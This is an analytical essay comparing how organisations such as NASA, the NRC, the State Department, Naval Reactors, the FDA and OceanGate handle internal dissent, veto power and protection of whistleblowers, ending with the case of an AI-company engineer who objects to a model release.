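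The separate chain of authority seems to have had more effect. According to the investigators, NASA's wider governance had to intervene to get additional data analysis before the final decision. At the time of the shuttle accidents, a programme manager had "near unilateral decision making", as Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, put it in *Lessons Learned from Challenger and Columbia Guide Starliner Decisions*. In 2024 people outside the programme had enough power to slow it down even though many inside it had stopped objecting. But NASA could also bring the crew home in a SpaceX capsule, which made caution far easier than it had usually been with the shuttle. Without that option, the same structure might have led to a different decision.

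The launch decision was a better occasion for a Formal Dissent. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Isaacman (2026), NASA's Administrator, wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had led to schedule pressure and tired decision-makers, and that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. An engineer who believed this would have expected little from a dissent that went first to those managers, though she had the right to take it above them. Neither Isaacman nor The Space Review mentions a Formal Dissent.

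NASA's overseers were slow to see the problem. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission in its report for 2024 (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reported that by December 2025 the panel had found that it was unclear for a long period who owned the risk and who had authority to decide, because NASA never declared a mishap during the flight. A route for escalating a disagreement is of limited use if nobody knows whose decision it is. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (Fortune, 2026) reported that NASA does not expect to put astronauts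 on Starliner again until 2028.

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, handles objections to a draft separately from objections to a settled position. Staff sign off on a document, or "concur", before the agency issues it. According to the NRC, an employee who helped write or review the document can instead file a non-concurrence while the draft can still be changed, and the agency must respond in writing.

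A Differing Professional Opinion challenges a position the NRC has already taken on a technical, legal or policy question. Under the agency's current directive, any employee or contractor can file one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* gives the example of an inspector who disagrees with a colleague's report. If he had no part in the report, he can't file a non-concurrence, but he can file a Differing Professional Opinion. Someone who has filed a non-concurrence and is unhappy with the answer can also file one.

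A panel of people who know the subject reviews the employee's dissenting opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. The NRC (2004) promised an impartial review, updates at each milestone and protection from retaliation. It also promised to recognise employees whose opinions had contributed significantly to the agency's work. Recognition is a sensible addition because a rule against punishment does not make dissent look like part of the job.

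Few people use the procedure. Staff filed 28 Differing Professional Opinions between 2004 and November 2014, or two to three a year, according to the NRC (2014). The agency decided 24 of them, and one employee withdrew theirs. The agency therefore usually finishes its reviews, but these figures don't cover how often a review changed the original decision. Non-concurrences appear to be more common, since the agency plots its yearly totals for 2007 to 2019 on a scale that runs to 25. This may be because refusing to sign a document is a smaller step than reopening a settled question, and it comes up in ordinary work.

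The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of its employees said they would be unwilling to file a Differing Professional Opinion. If the agency had 3,000 employees, that would be 450 people, compared with fewer than three who file in a typical year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports instead that only 15% would be *willing*. The group has probably reversed the result, since the agency was describing its own survey. The group also reports that 53% of staff thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence, a figure that deserves some caution for the same reason.

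Other surveys strongly suggest that many employees were worried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* quotes 2015 survey results that appear in the agency's own study of reprisals. In those results, 77% of employees said it was safe to speak up at the NRC, but only 64% said that people could take the truth up the chain of command, as a formal route requires, without fear of reprisal.

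In the same survey, 20% of respondents had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. One well-known case could reach 600 people in an agency of 3,000, so this figure doesn't measure how often retaliation happens. But it helps explain why so many employees fear a procedure that so few have used.

Evidence from people who had filed objections is thinner. Utility Dive reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had used the Differing Professional Opinion procedure felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that there may have been only one respondent. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that when a senator raised complaints of retaliation that year, an NRC spokesman replied that not all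 formal objections end badly, and gave the example of one filed by the chief of the risk analysis division. A division chief's experience is weak evidence of how a junior inspector would be treated.

The fear of reprisals is also decades old. The NRC reviewed its procedures in 1987, 1989 and 1994, and each time found that this fear had generally kept staff opinion of them from improving, according to its Office of the Inspector General. In 2019 the agency was still considering how employees should report retaliation for raising safety concerns. It had rewritten its directives several times over those three decades, which suggests that better rules alone don't remove the fear.

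### The Dissent Channel and the Kabul cable

The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War so that diplomats could disagree with policy in confidence, without going through superiors who might block the message. The department's Policy Planning Staff handles messages and replies. The writer is entitled to a reply but, unlike a dissenter under NASA's procedure, not to a new decision by a higher authority.

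On 13 July 2021, 23 staff members at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to send a cable to the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. American troops were due to leave Afghanistan by 31 August. The staff described the Taliban's rapid advance, warned that Afghan forces might collapse and called for a larger evacuation effort, according to The Washington Times (2021), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. They also wanted the US government to speak plainly about Taliban atrocities, a source told NBC Bay Area (2021).

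*Blinken's Own Staffers Warned Him of Quick Afghan Collapse* (Newser, 2021) reports that Blinken personally reviewed the cable. Kabul fell on 15 August, 33 days after the cable, and the evacuation from its airport was chaotic. The channel had gotten a warning to the most senior official while he could still act on it, which NASA's hierarchy failed to do before Challenger.

The warning's effect is harder to determine. On 14 July, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, too soon after the cable for it to have been the main cause. The government had evidently already begun some of what the signatories asked for, but it did not prepare for a collapse within weeks. The White House later said nobody had expected Afghanistan to fall so quickly.

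Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read the cable and the department's reply in May 2023 and wrote that the dissenters had predicted events with remarkable accuracy (McCaul, 2023). He was investigating a Democratic administration, so he had a political reason to emphasise the warning. Newser's summary also suggests that the signatories expected Kabul to fall soon after 31 August, but it fell 16 days before that date. Even so, an official who had planned around their forecast would have been much better prepared than one who expected the Afghan government to last for months.

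The 23 signatories worked in the same embassy and had presumably discussed the situation, so their warnings were not independent. But their signatures showed that the worry was not limited to one pessimist, and signing together probably made objecting easier.

The department resisted showing the cable to Congress. It first offered summaries and a briefing, and McCaul threatened to hold Blinken in contempt, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The department eventually gave way, and McCaul said in a statement that Congress had never seen a dissent cable before (Vote Smart, *McCaul Secures Access to Dissent Cable for All HFAC Members*). Several former ambassadors thought that giving Congress access would not discourage future dissenters, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response*. They may be right, but retired ambassadors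 have less to lose by dissenting than junior diplomats do.

Secrecy also makes the channel hard to evaluate, because cables that predicted disasters which never happened stay in the files.

### The procedures compared

| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | State Department Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any individual or organisation in NASA, whatever their rank | Employees who helped to write or review the document | Any employee or contractor | The department's diplomats, alone or together |
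| When | After a decision | Before the agency issues the document | After the agency has taken a position | At any time |
| What they write | A joint memo with the other side | A form explaining the objection | A statement of the differing view | A cable or memo |
| Who reviews | The next level of management and the technical authority | Managers responsible for the document | A panel of knowledgeable people | The Policy Planning Staff |
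| How fast | "Timely", with a faster path for urgent cases | Before the document goes out | "Prompt", with news of each milestone | Weeks or months for a full reply |
| Who decides | Each level in turn, up to the Administrator | The official who signs the document | A senior manager, with an appeal | Officials in charge of the policy, who need not reopen it |
| What answer is owed | A written decision | A written response | A written decision | A written reply |
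| What the organisation keeps | The decision, and a list of dissents at each centre | The form and the response | A case file | The cable and the reply, in confidence |

For a decision with a fixed date, the biggest difference is timing. A non-concurrence comes before the agency commits itself, while a Formal Dissent normally begins after the project has decided, when the decision-makers have a reason to defend their choice. NASA's oral presentations and faster path reduce the delay, but the dissenter still has to act in the short time between the decision and the launch. The Kabul signatories had about a month before the city fell, so a careful reply that took five weeks would have come too late.

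### Whether procedure changes behaviour

Defenders of these procedures can argue that the small number of filings is a sign of success. Managers who know that a dispute could reach the Administrator have a reason to settle it early, and writing the joint memo may resolve it before anyone has to decide. On this view, a formal route works much like a right to sue, which affects how people behave even when nobody goes to court. Critics see the procedure as a ritual that the organisation can point to after an accident, while employees know that people who use it suffer for it or get nowhere.

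A low number of formal dissents can mean that few employees have serious disagreements, or that most of those who do never file. Suppose an agency has 3,000 employees and receives about three formal dissents a year. If one employee in 1,000 has a serious disagreement each year that ordinary discussion can't resolve, all three of them file. If one in 50 does, there are 60 such employees, and 57 of them keep quiet or give up.

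Other evidence makes the first possibility unlikely. At Goddard, the most common form of churn is a strong disagreement over an accepted risk that nobody has turned into a Formal Dissent. A successful deterrent should prevent such disagreements. In 2015, about a third of NRC staff did not agree that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The people who gave up during the Starliner dispute worked at NASA, which had spent two decades building a formal route for them. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* (2016) had even told programme managers to seek out dissent actively.

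Procedure still has some effect, despite the critics' objections. The Kabul cable needed a channel that bypassed the usual layers, and it reached Blinken. The technical authorities were frustrated in 2024, but people outside the Starliner programme still got the extra analysis. In both cases the rules affected what happened to a disagreement after someone expressed it, but they did much less to encourage people to express one.

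Objecting is probably easier when everyone has to state a position. If a release form requires each reviewer to write "concur" or "do not concur", with a reason, a reviewer who objects is completing a routine task rather than starting a case against her manager. The higher number of non-concurrences at the NRC is consistent with this, although staff there also have more chances to object because they sign so many documents. Reviewers may write "concur" without thinking, and an organisation can check for this by surveying them anonymously about serious disagreements they did not record. It could then compare the answers with the filings to see whether three recorded dissents a year reflected three people with serious disagreements or 60.

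## What the decision-maker must do with a disagreement

An organisation that gives dissenters a formal route to someone with authority must also decide what that person has to do with a disagreement. The weakest rule requires the organisation only to keep a record, and the strongest lets the dissenter stop the decision. Stronger rules give a warning more influence over the decision, but they are more burdensome and give both sides more to gain by abusing them.

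| What happens to the objection | Cost | Abuse by dissenters | Abuse by managers | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone records it | A few minutes | Filing vague worries in order to claim foresight later | Treating the filing as the end of the matter | The people who decided can't recall it |
| It reaches the decision-maker unedited | Reading time | Sending long memos about trifles | Burying it in an annex | The summary is more certain than the original |
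| The decision-maker answers it in writing | Hours or days of senior people's time | Answering every answer | Sending a stock reply | The reply ignores the dissenter's reason |
| The organisation publishes it | Embarrassment and lost confidentiality | Writing for the press | Publishing selectively, or only afterwards | Staff stop writing frankly |
| It delays the decision | Whatever waiting costs, including to outsiders | Objecting late to run out the clock | Allowing too little time for a real review | The delay ends and nobody has learned anything |
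| It stops the decision | All the benefits of a sound decision | Trading consent for favours | Appointing someone who will always consent | Nobody ever uses the power, or managers work around it |

### The dissent in the Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, they wrote it in a few weeks because Congress was about to vote on going to war. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

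The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed, and its dissent appears in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, given how many Iraq wanted, how it tested them and how little it did to hide the purchases. Experts at the Energy Department also thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. In an annex, INR called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

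INR was right about the tubes. After the invasion, investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* points out that the tubes matched those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The agencies therefore had good evidence against their conclusion before the war. But analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and they dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story.

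The agencies recorded INR's dissent, but it had little effect. Dawn's *W. House admits using UK claim* (2003) reported that President George W. Bush publicly repeated a British claim about African uranium in 2003, although INR had already rejected the idea. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told reporters that the objection was a "standard INR footnote" 59 pages from the bulk of the estimate, and that neither she nor the president had known of the concern (White House, 2003). Another official said the president "is not a fact-checker", according to the NZ Herald.

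Rice also said that such estimates contain footnotes all the time. Readers who constantly see dissents will probably skip most of them unless someone points out which ones undermine a central claim. But placement doesn't explain everything, because INR's view on the nuclear programme was in the summary at the front. George Tenet, who then ran the CIA, told the New York Times that the administration had heard the alternative views about the tubes. If that is right, the bigger weakness was that nobody had to answer those views.

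The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate shows what can happen when an organisation edits dissent before passing it on. The agencies left out the objections of INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). They also removed the words "We judge" from a statement that Iraq had some biological agents. Secrecy can justify cutting details about sources, but the White House released parts of the estimate in July 2003, including INR's doubts about uranium, so readers could have learned in 2002 that the agencies disagreed.

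A stronger rule might still not have changed the decision to go to war. INR's dissent in the summary concerned nuclear weapons, and the agencies were also wrong about chemical and biological ones.

### Written answers at Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, requires its engineers to answer dissent in writing. When one of its laboratories recommends a technical change, the recommendation has to include any dissenting opinion and the reasons for not following it. NASA (2003) compared Naval Reactors' methods with those of the shuttle programme. By 2003, Naval Reactors had more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.

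An engineer at headquarters then writes a reply and sends it to every specialist who must agree to it. The director, an admiral, gets a copy at the same time and can hold the reply. If the specialists can't agree, those who object write a dissent, and the admiral considers it alongside the proposal. He then decides or asks for more work.

In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman told Congress in 2003 that as director he gave a minority opinion "the same weight as the consensus view". This is a good rule when listening to arguments, because it gives the minority enough time to explain itself, but it would be a poor rule for making the decision. If nine specialists with independent evidence favour a change and one opposes it, the nine will usually be right, unless the tenth knows something they don't.

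When nobody disagrees, Naval Reactors makes management responsible for ensuring that someone examines the proposal critically, so a manager can't defend a bad decision by pointing out that nobody objected. Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the rule. Goodin's *A Silent Safety Program* quotes the Board contrasting it with NASA, where dissent had trouble rising through the hierarchy. Naval Reactors also gets criticism without appointing a devil's advocate by having one laboratory independently review the components that the other designs.

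Most of this evidence comes from the programme itself. Bowman said dissenters never feared reprisal, but the head of an organisation is badly placed to know. Neither he nor NASA counted how often the minority prevailed. Naval Reactors also has unusual advantages. Its director serves for eight years and personally interviews the engineers he hires, and its main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses. A company that adopted written dissents but kept paying its managers bonuses for launching on time might benefit much less from the practice.

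### The approval of eteplirsen

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen against its reviewers' advice. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal genetic disease in which boys lose their muscles because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug's effect on a biological measurement is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The dispute was over whether eteplirsen raised dystrophin enough to meet this standard.

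*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes how the FDA handled a disagreement over whether to approve the drug. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, had leaned towards approval since 2014. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, opposed it, as did the review team. An outside committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval in April. On 4 May, before she had seen even drafts of their reviews, Woodcock told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug. When she circulated her reasons in July, one reviewer who knew the relevant research well made no comment, believing she had already decided.

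The objectors did win a delay. They urged Woodcock to wait for muscle samples from another trial, and in June the FDA promised the manufacturer, Sarepta, a quick approval if these showed a "meaningful" increase in dystrophin. In 12 patients, the average increase was between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level. Unger accepted from these results that the drug raised dystrophin, but the dispute continued because nobody had agreed beforehand how large an increase would be meaningful. Unger thought patients needed levels of 10% or more, and Woodcock rejected that minimum, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Earlier samples had averaged less than 1%, so if the two had written down their thresholds in May, they would have seen that the new samples were very unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

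The delay also affected people outside the agency. In July, Duchenne specialists wrote to Woodcock with concerns about the wait (UCLA (2016)). Woodcock had argued at the committee meeting that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the opposite mistake of failing to approve one that works, which harms patients. Anyone working out whether a delay is worthwhile has to include such harms, even if the organisation doesn't bear them.

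Unger appealed on 18 July. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip a review by a panel of experts, partly because it could have taken another 50 working days. Going by the dates in Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016), the appeal took nearly nine weeks, so skipping the panel saved little time. It also gave Unger a weaker review, because the appeal board could examine only whether Woodcock had heard him and considered the evidence. The board found that she had. It noted that only Woodcock, who had "resolved the conflict in her own favor", had formally reviewed his scientific argument.

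The board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene experts. Borio, the board's chair, personally thought the evidence was inadequate. Califf deferred to Woodcock. He later explained that he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). That was a good reason not to decide alone, but a panel of scientists could have advised him without bringing politics into it.

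The FDA then published the internal dispute. This let doctors and patients see how weak the objectors thought the evidence was, though too late to influence the approval. Secrecy had already caused suspicion. Miceli and Nelson (2016), two of the Duchenne specialists, had blamed the delay on an "undisclosed ongoing internal debate". Publication also gave critics material to use against the agency. Califf's memo called for the retraction of a 2013 paper on the drug. BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction* reports that the journal's editor dismissed the memo as the product of "internal political squabbling".

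### What later evidence showed

Ten years later, it is still unclear how much eteplirsen helps. BioPharma Dive reported in 2025 that the FDA had required Sarepta to test whether higher doses worked better, but not whether the drug slowed the disease. *Eteplirsen Efficacy and Safety* (McDonald, 2021) found that treated patients' walking declined more slowly than that of untreated patients from outside the trial. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the comparison after the trial, the treated patients knew they were getting the drug, and a walking test depends partly on effort.

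There is better evidence on two related Sarepta drugs, golodirsen and casimersen. The FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, also because they raised dystrophin (NeurologyLive, 2026). In a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, they did not significantly improve how fast patients climbed steps after 96 weeks (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial*, 2025). This counts against the idea that a small rise in dystrophin predicts a benefit, though less directly for eteplirsen, which acts on a different part of the gene.

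Unger's other prediction, that the approval would set a precedent, was more accurate. The same dispute returned over golodirsen. He objected again, and a more senior official granted the company's appeal, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

None of this settles whether the approval was a misjudgement given the evidence available in 2016, because the law required only a reasonable likelihood of benefit and did not define "reasonable". But the FDA published both sides' reasons, so outsiders can compare them with the later results.

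### The authority to stop

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves that part of the line. The worker sees things that managers can't. Someone checks the concern immediately and the stop is usually short, so a false alarm does little harm.

Naval Reactors tells its people to stop work if conditions don't match the written procedure. This rule is easier to use than one that tells people to stop when they see danger, because a junior technician can point to the mismatch without arguing that it could cause an accident.

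Large, public decisions are especially hard to stop. Thiokol in effect had a veto over Challenger's launch, so its managers were the people to persuade, and they gave way to NASA, their customer. A person with the power to stop a decision needs protection from those who want it to go ahead.

An organisation will also miss weaker warnings if its staff can only stay silent or call for a complete halt. Someone who sees a 10% chance that something is wrong may be willing to ask for a written answer or another day of tests, but not to call for a launch to be cancelled.

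### Who should hold a veto

Giving a veto to more people catches more errors but also blocks more good decisions. Suppose a company has five experts whose judgements are independent, and each, like the expert in the earlier example, objects to 60% of misjudgements and 15% of sound decisions.

| Rule | Misjudgements stopped | Sound decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One expert has a veto | 60% | 15% |
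| Any one of five can stop the decision | 99% | 56% |
| Any two of five can stop it together | 91% | 16% |

Requiring two objections to stop a decision looks much better than giving everyone a veto, but it fails when only one person has seen the crucial evidence. A company could let one expert's objection trigger a short delay, so the others can examine the evidence, and require two objections to stop the decision. The real figures would also differ, because colleagues influence one another and may object less readily when an objection has larger consequences.

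A veto is most useful when the person who holds it understands the danger, can see the original evidence and doesn't gain from the launch. Her pay and promotion should not depend on the manager whose project she may stop. She should not gain from refusing either, since she could withhold her consent until she gets a larger budget or a favour for her team.

People can also use an objection strategically without a veto. If only "critical" concerns can delay a decision, dissenters have a reason to call every concern critical. Managers can schedule the review so late that any objection looks like sabotage, or keep asking different experts until one agrees. An organisation can discourage these tactics on both sides by setting the review date and choosing the reviewers in advance, and by asking objectors what evidence would change their minds. It should still accept an answer that names a test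 nobody has run.

### Whether a veto weakens responsibility

Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors, believed that responsibility can rest only in a single person. The programme's safety specialists can object to a proposal, but they have no special veto, and the admiral settles disputes that others can't. Rickover's view is a serious objection to giving safety officers a veto. An executive who knows that a safety officer can stop a launch may examine the risks less carefully, and after an accident she can say that the safety officer approved the launch. The safety officer may become too cautious, because people will blame her for an accident but rarely for the lost benefits of a product she stopped.

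But a single responsible person can be overconfident. Woodcock was openly responsible for approving eteplirsen and by all accounts acted in good faith, yet she was a party to the dispute and the only person who formally judged its substance. Holding someone responsible afterwards does little for the people a bad decision has harmed.

For most decisions, an organisation can avoid this problem by letting an objection stop the decision until the responsible executive, and only she, lifts the stop in writing, under her own name, and answers the dissenter's reasons. An expert who took no part in the dispute should first give her a written opinion on its substance, which Unger never got from a panel. The executive remains responsible, and she can't later say, as Rice did, that she was unaware of the concern.

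A veto that the decision-maker can't override makes more sense when she stands to gain from going ahead, other people would suffer most of the harm, and nobody could undo it. The veto holder should then answer to the board rather than to the executive, and should have to give written reasons for consenting as well as for refusing. Otherwise the veto holder can protect herself by refusing everything, or please her colleagues by approving whatever they send her.

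## Protecting the people who disagree

Rules that require executives to answer an objection are of little use to someone who is fired for making it. OceanGate, an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, fired an employee for objecting. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people on board, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

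### The dismissal at OceanGate

David Lochridge was OceanGate's director of marine operations from 2016 to 2018, and his job included the safety of crew and clients. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how he inspected the submersible before its engineers handed it over to his team. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a list of 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he wanted the company to deal with them before holding any trials. The next day he argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other senior staff. OceanGate fired him on 23 January, explaining in the termination letter that he and Rush were "at an impasse" over the hull.

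In February Lochridge filed a retaliation complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He relied on the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects only seafarers, and sent OSHA his job description as proof that he was one, according to emails in the case file that the U.S. Coast Guard published. OceanGate then sued him, partly for sharing confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator saw the lawsuit as a "big red flag", but he had a backlog of cases and never started the investigation. The investigator also emailed a Coast Guard official about the complaint, but the official did not receive the email. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over.

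After the implosion, Lochridge testified that it had been "inevitable something was going to happen" (Michigan Public, 2025). His inspection report is better evidence of what he believed in 2018.

The Coast Guard listed eight primary causes of the Titan submersible disaster, including OceanGate's use of firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It also called OSHA's failure to investigate a missed opportunity, since early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic trips. The investigators wanted a new agreement between the two agencies on handling whistleblowers, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

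Lochridge worried about OceanGate's first hull, but the second was the one that imploded. A pilot found a crack in the first hull in May 2019, a month after four people had gone down to 3,760 metres in it, and OceanGate later built the second. The crack supports Lochridge's view that the first hull needed more tests before anyone dived in it, though it doesn't show that he would have found the faults in the second.

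In the spring of 2019 another objector, OceanGate's director of engineering, had more success. He refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition because the hull seemed to be flexing too much. Rush wanted the director's approval, so he scheduled more test dives. Lochridge had no such power when he objected, and his legal protection depended on whether he counted as a sailor.

### How often employers retaliate

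Estimates of how often retaliation happens vary widely. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. Each time, about a third of those who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that surveys workers in many industries, put the rate among Americans who reported misconduct at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in who answered and what they counted as retaliation.

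The surveys can overcount or undercount retaliation, because some employees blame their report for an unrelated setback and others never learn that it was the reason they missed a promotion. Both surveys also concerned misconduct, and a manager may react less angrily to a colleague who disputes a risk estimate than to one who accuses him of fraud.

Some widely quoted figures do not measure the rate of retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. This is a weak reason to avoid internal channels, because most whistleblowers start there. AIWI also reports that insiders had first raised their concerns internally in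 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021.

If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally, they would be about six times as likely as the others to become a retaliation case (95/75 divided by 5/25). If 95% did, the two groups would face the same risk. Neither figure measures how often internal reports lead to retaliation. Internal reporters could make up 95% of retaliation cases whether employers punished one in 100 of them or one in two. People who go straight to a regulator may also be safer simply because their employer doesn't know who they are.

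Researchers have had more success finding out when retaliation is likely. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled whistleblowing studies and concluded that the setting predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. Michael Rehg, Marcia Miceli and colleagues surveyed staff at a large US military base in 2008 and found that whistleblowers who lacked support from others reported more retaliation. Lochridge's case fits this pattern, since the Coast Guard found that Rush and other senior officials met his recommendations with disdain. An executive can't choose who will object, but she can make sure that an objector has at least one senior ally.

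Protecting employees may make them less afraid to report problems without improving a company's decisions. In *Whistleblower Protection*, a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), participants reported more misbehaviour when rules protected them. The extra reports did not bring the improvement in detection and deterrence that the theory had predicted. Unfounded claims made each report less informative, but this explained only part of the shortfall.

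### Testing the hotline

Many companies protect people who report concerns by running a hotline, which may take reports by telephone, web page or email. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether these hotlines work by contacting nearly 250 firms with four questions about possible misconduct, covering manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each question described a concern and asked the firm what to do.

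About a fifth of the firms had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, a web link to the wrong site or an email address that returned messages. Roughly 90% answered in time, which is evidence against the view that firms set up hotlines only for show.

An earlier version of the study, in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), reports that most firms asked for more information before giving advice. On bribery, however, firms with signs of weak internal controls tended to reply, without asking anything further, that the employee could go ahead.

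Soltes tested whether firms answered, which is easier than investigating properly. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT who found that the company had received more than seven hotline calls about one theft scheme over two years. ADT lost over $100,000, and the manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

None of the four questions involved a disagreement about risk. A hotline operator who knows where to send a harassment complaint may not know what to do with a report that a safety test was too easy. An AI developer can test its hotline by submitting such a report, telling only one board member, and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who understands it.

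### What anonymity costs

Anonymity makes people more willing to report, according to psychological research that Soltes cites. It also makes reports harder to resolve and frivolous ones easier to send. In his sample, 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. These firms were more likely to have weak controls and recent regulatory violations, so reporting was often more frightening where employees had the most to report.

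Some systems partly solve the difficulty of following up by letting an investigator exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. But the reporter can stop replying, and nobody can invite her to the meeting where people discuss her objection.

Anonymity also hides expertise, which matters more in a dispute about risk than in a report of theft. An investigator can check a suspicious invoice no matter who reported it, but the value of a message like "I think this safeguard will fail within a week" depends heavily on whether the sender built the safeguard.

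The invented expert from the earlier example objects before 60% of misjudgements and 15% of sound decisions. Suppose a colleague who knows little about the subject objects before 30% of both. Over 2,000 decisions, 100 of them misjudgements, the two write 90 notes about misjudgements and 855 about sound decisions. If the notes are unsigned, the chance that any one of them is about a misjudgement is only about 9.5%, compared with 5% for a decision picked at random. If they are signed, a reader can tell that the chance is 17% for the expert's notes and still 5% for the colleague's.

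A company can recover some of this information through an intermediary, who learns the writer's name and tells the decision-maker only that the writer ran the tests in question. This keeps the writer anonymous if 40 people ran the tests, but if only four did and three of them have already spoken in favour of the release, everyone will know who wrote the note.

In a small team, the evidence in an anonymous report can identify its writer. An executive could investigate the statement "The model completed the third stage on Tuesday when I changed the prompt," but only one person could have written it. "I am worried about biological risk" could come from anyone, but it gives the executive nothing to examine. Someone who relies on anonymity therefore has a reason to leave out her best evidence. If her manager guesses correctly and punishes her, she may also be worse off than if she had signed the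 report, because it will be harder to prove he knew she wrote it.

### An engineer who alleges no violation

In AI releases, protection matters most when an objection rests on judgement. An engineer might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. She and the executives accept the same results, but she puts the chance that the release will contribute to many deaths at 3%, while they put it at 0.3% and plan to go ahead. She has leaked no secrets and accuses nobody of breaking a rule. She wants to tell the executives, and perhaps a regulator, that the executives are wrong, without losing her job.

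Most American whistleblower law would not help her. California's general law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and she isn't reporting one. Federal law on financial misconduct is narrower still. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people who report only inside their company. Most American technology companies also employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them without giving a reason.

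Contracts can also keep people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from these terms. In July insiders alleged that its agreements also seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators, and in October it became the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

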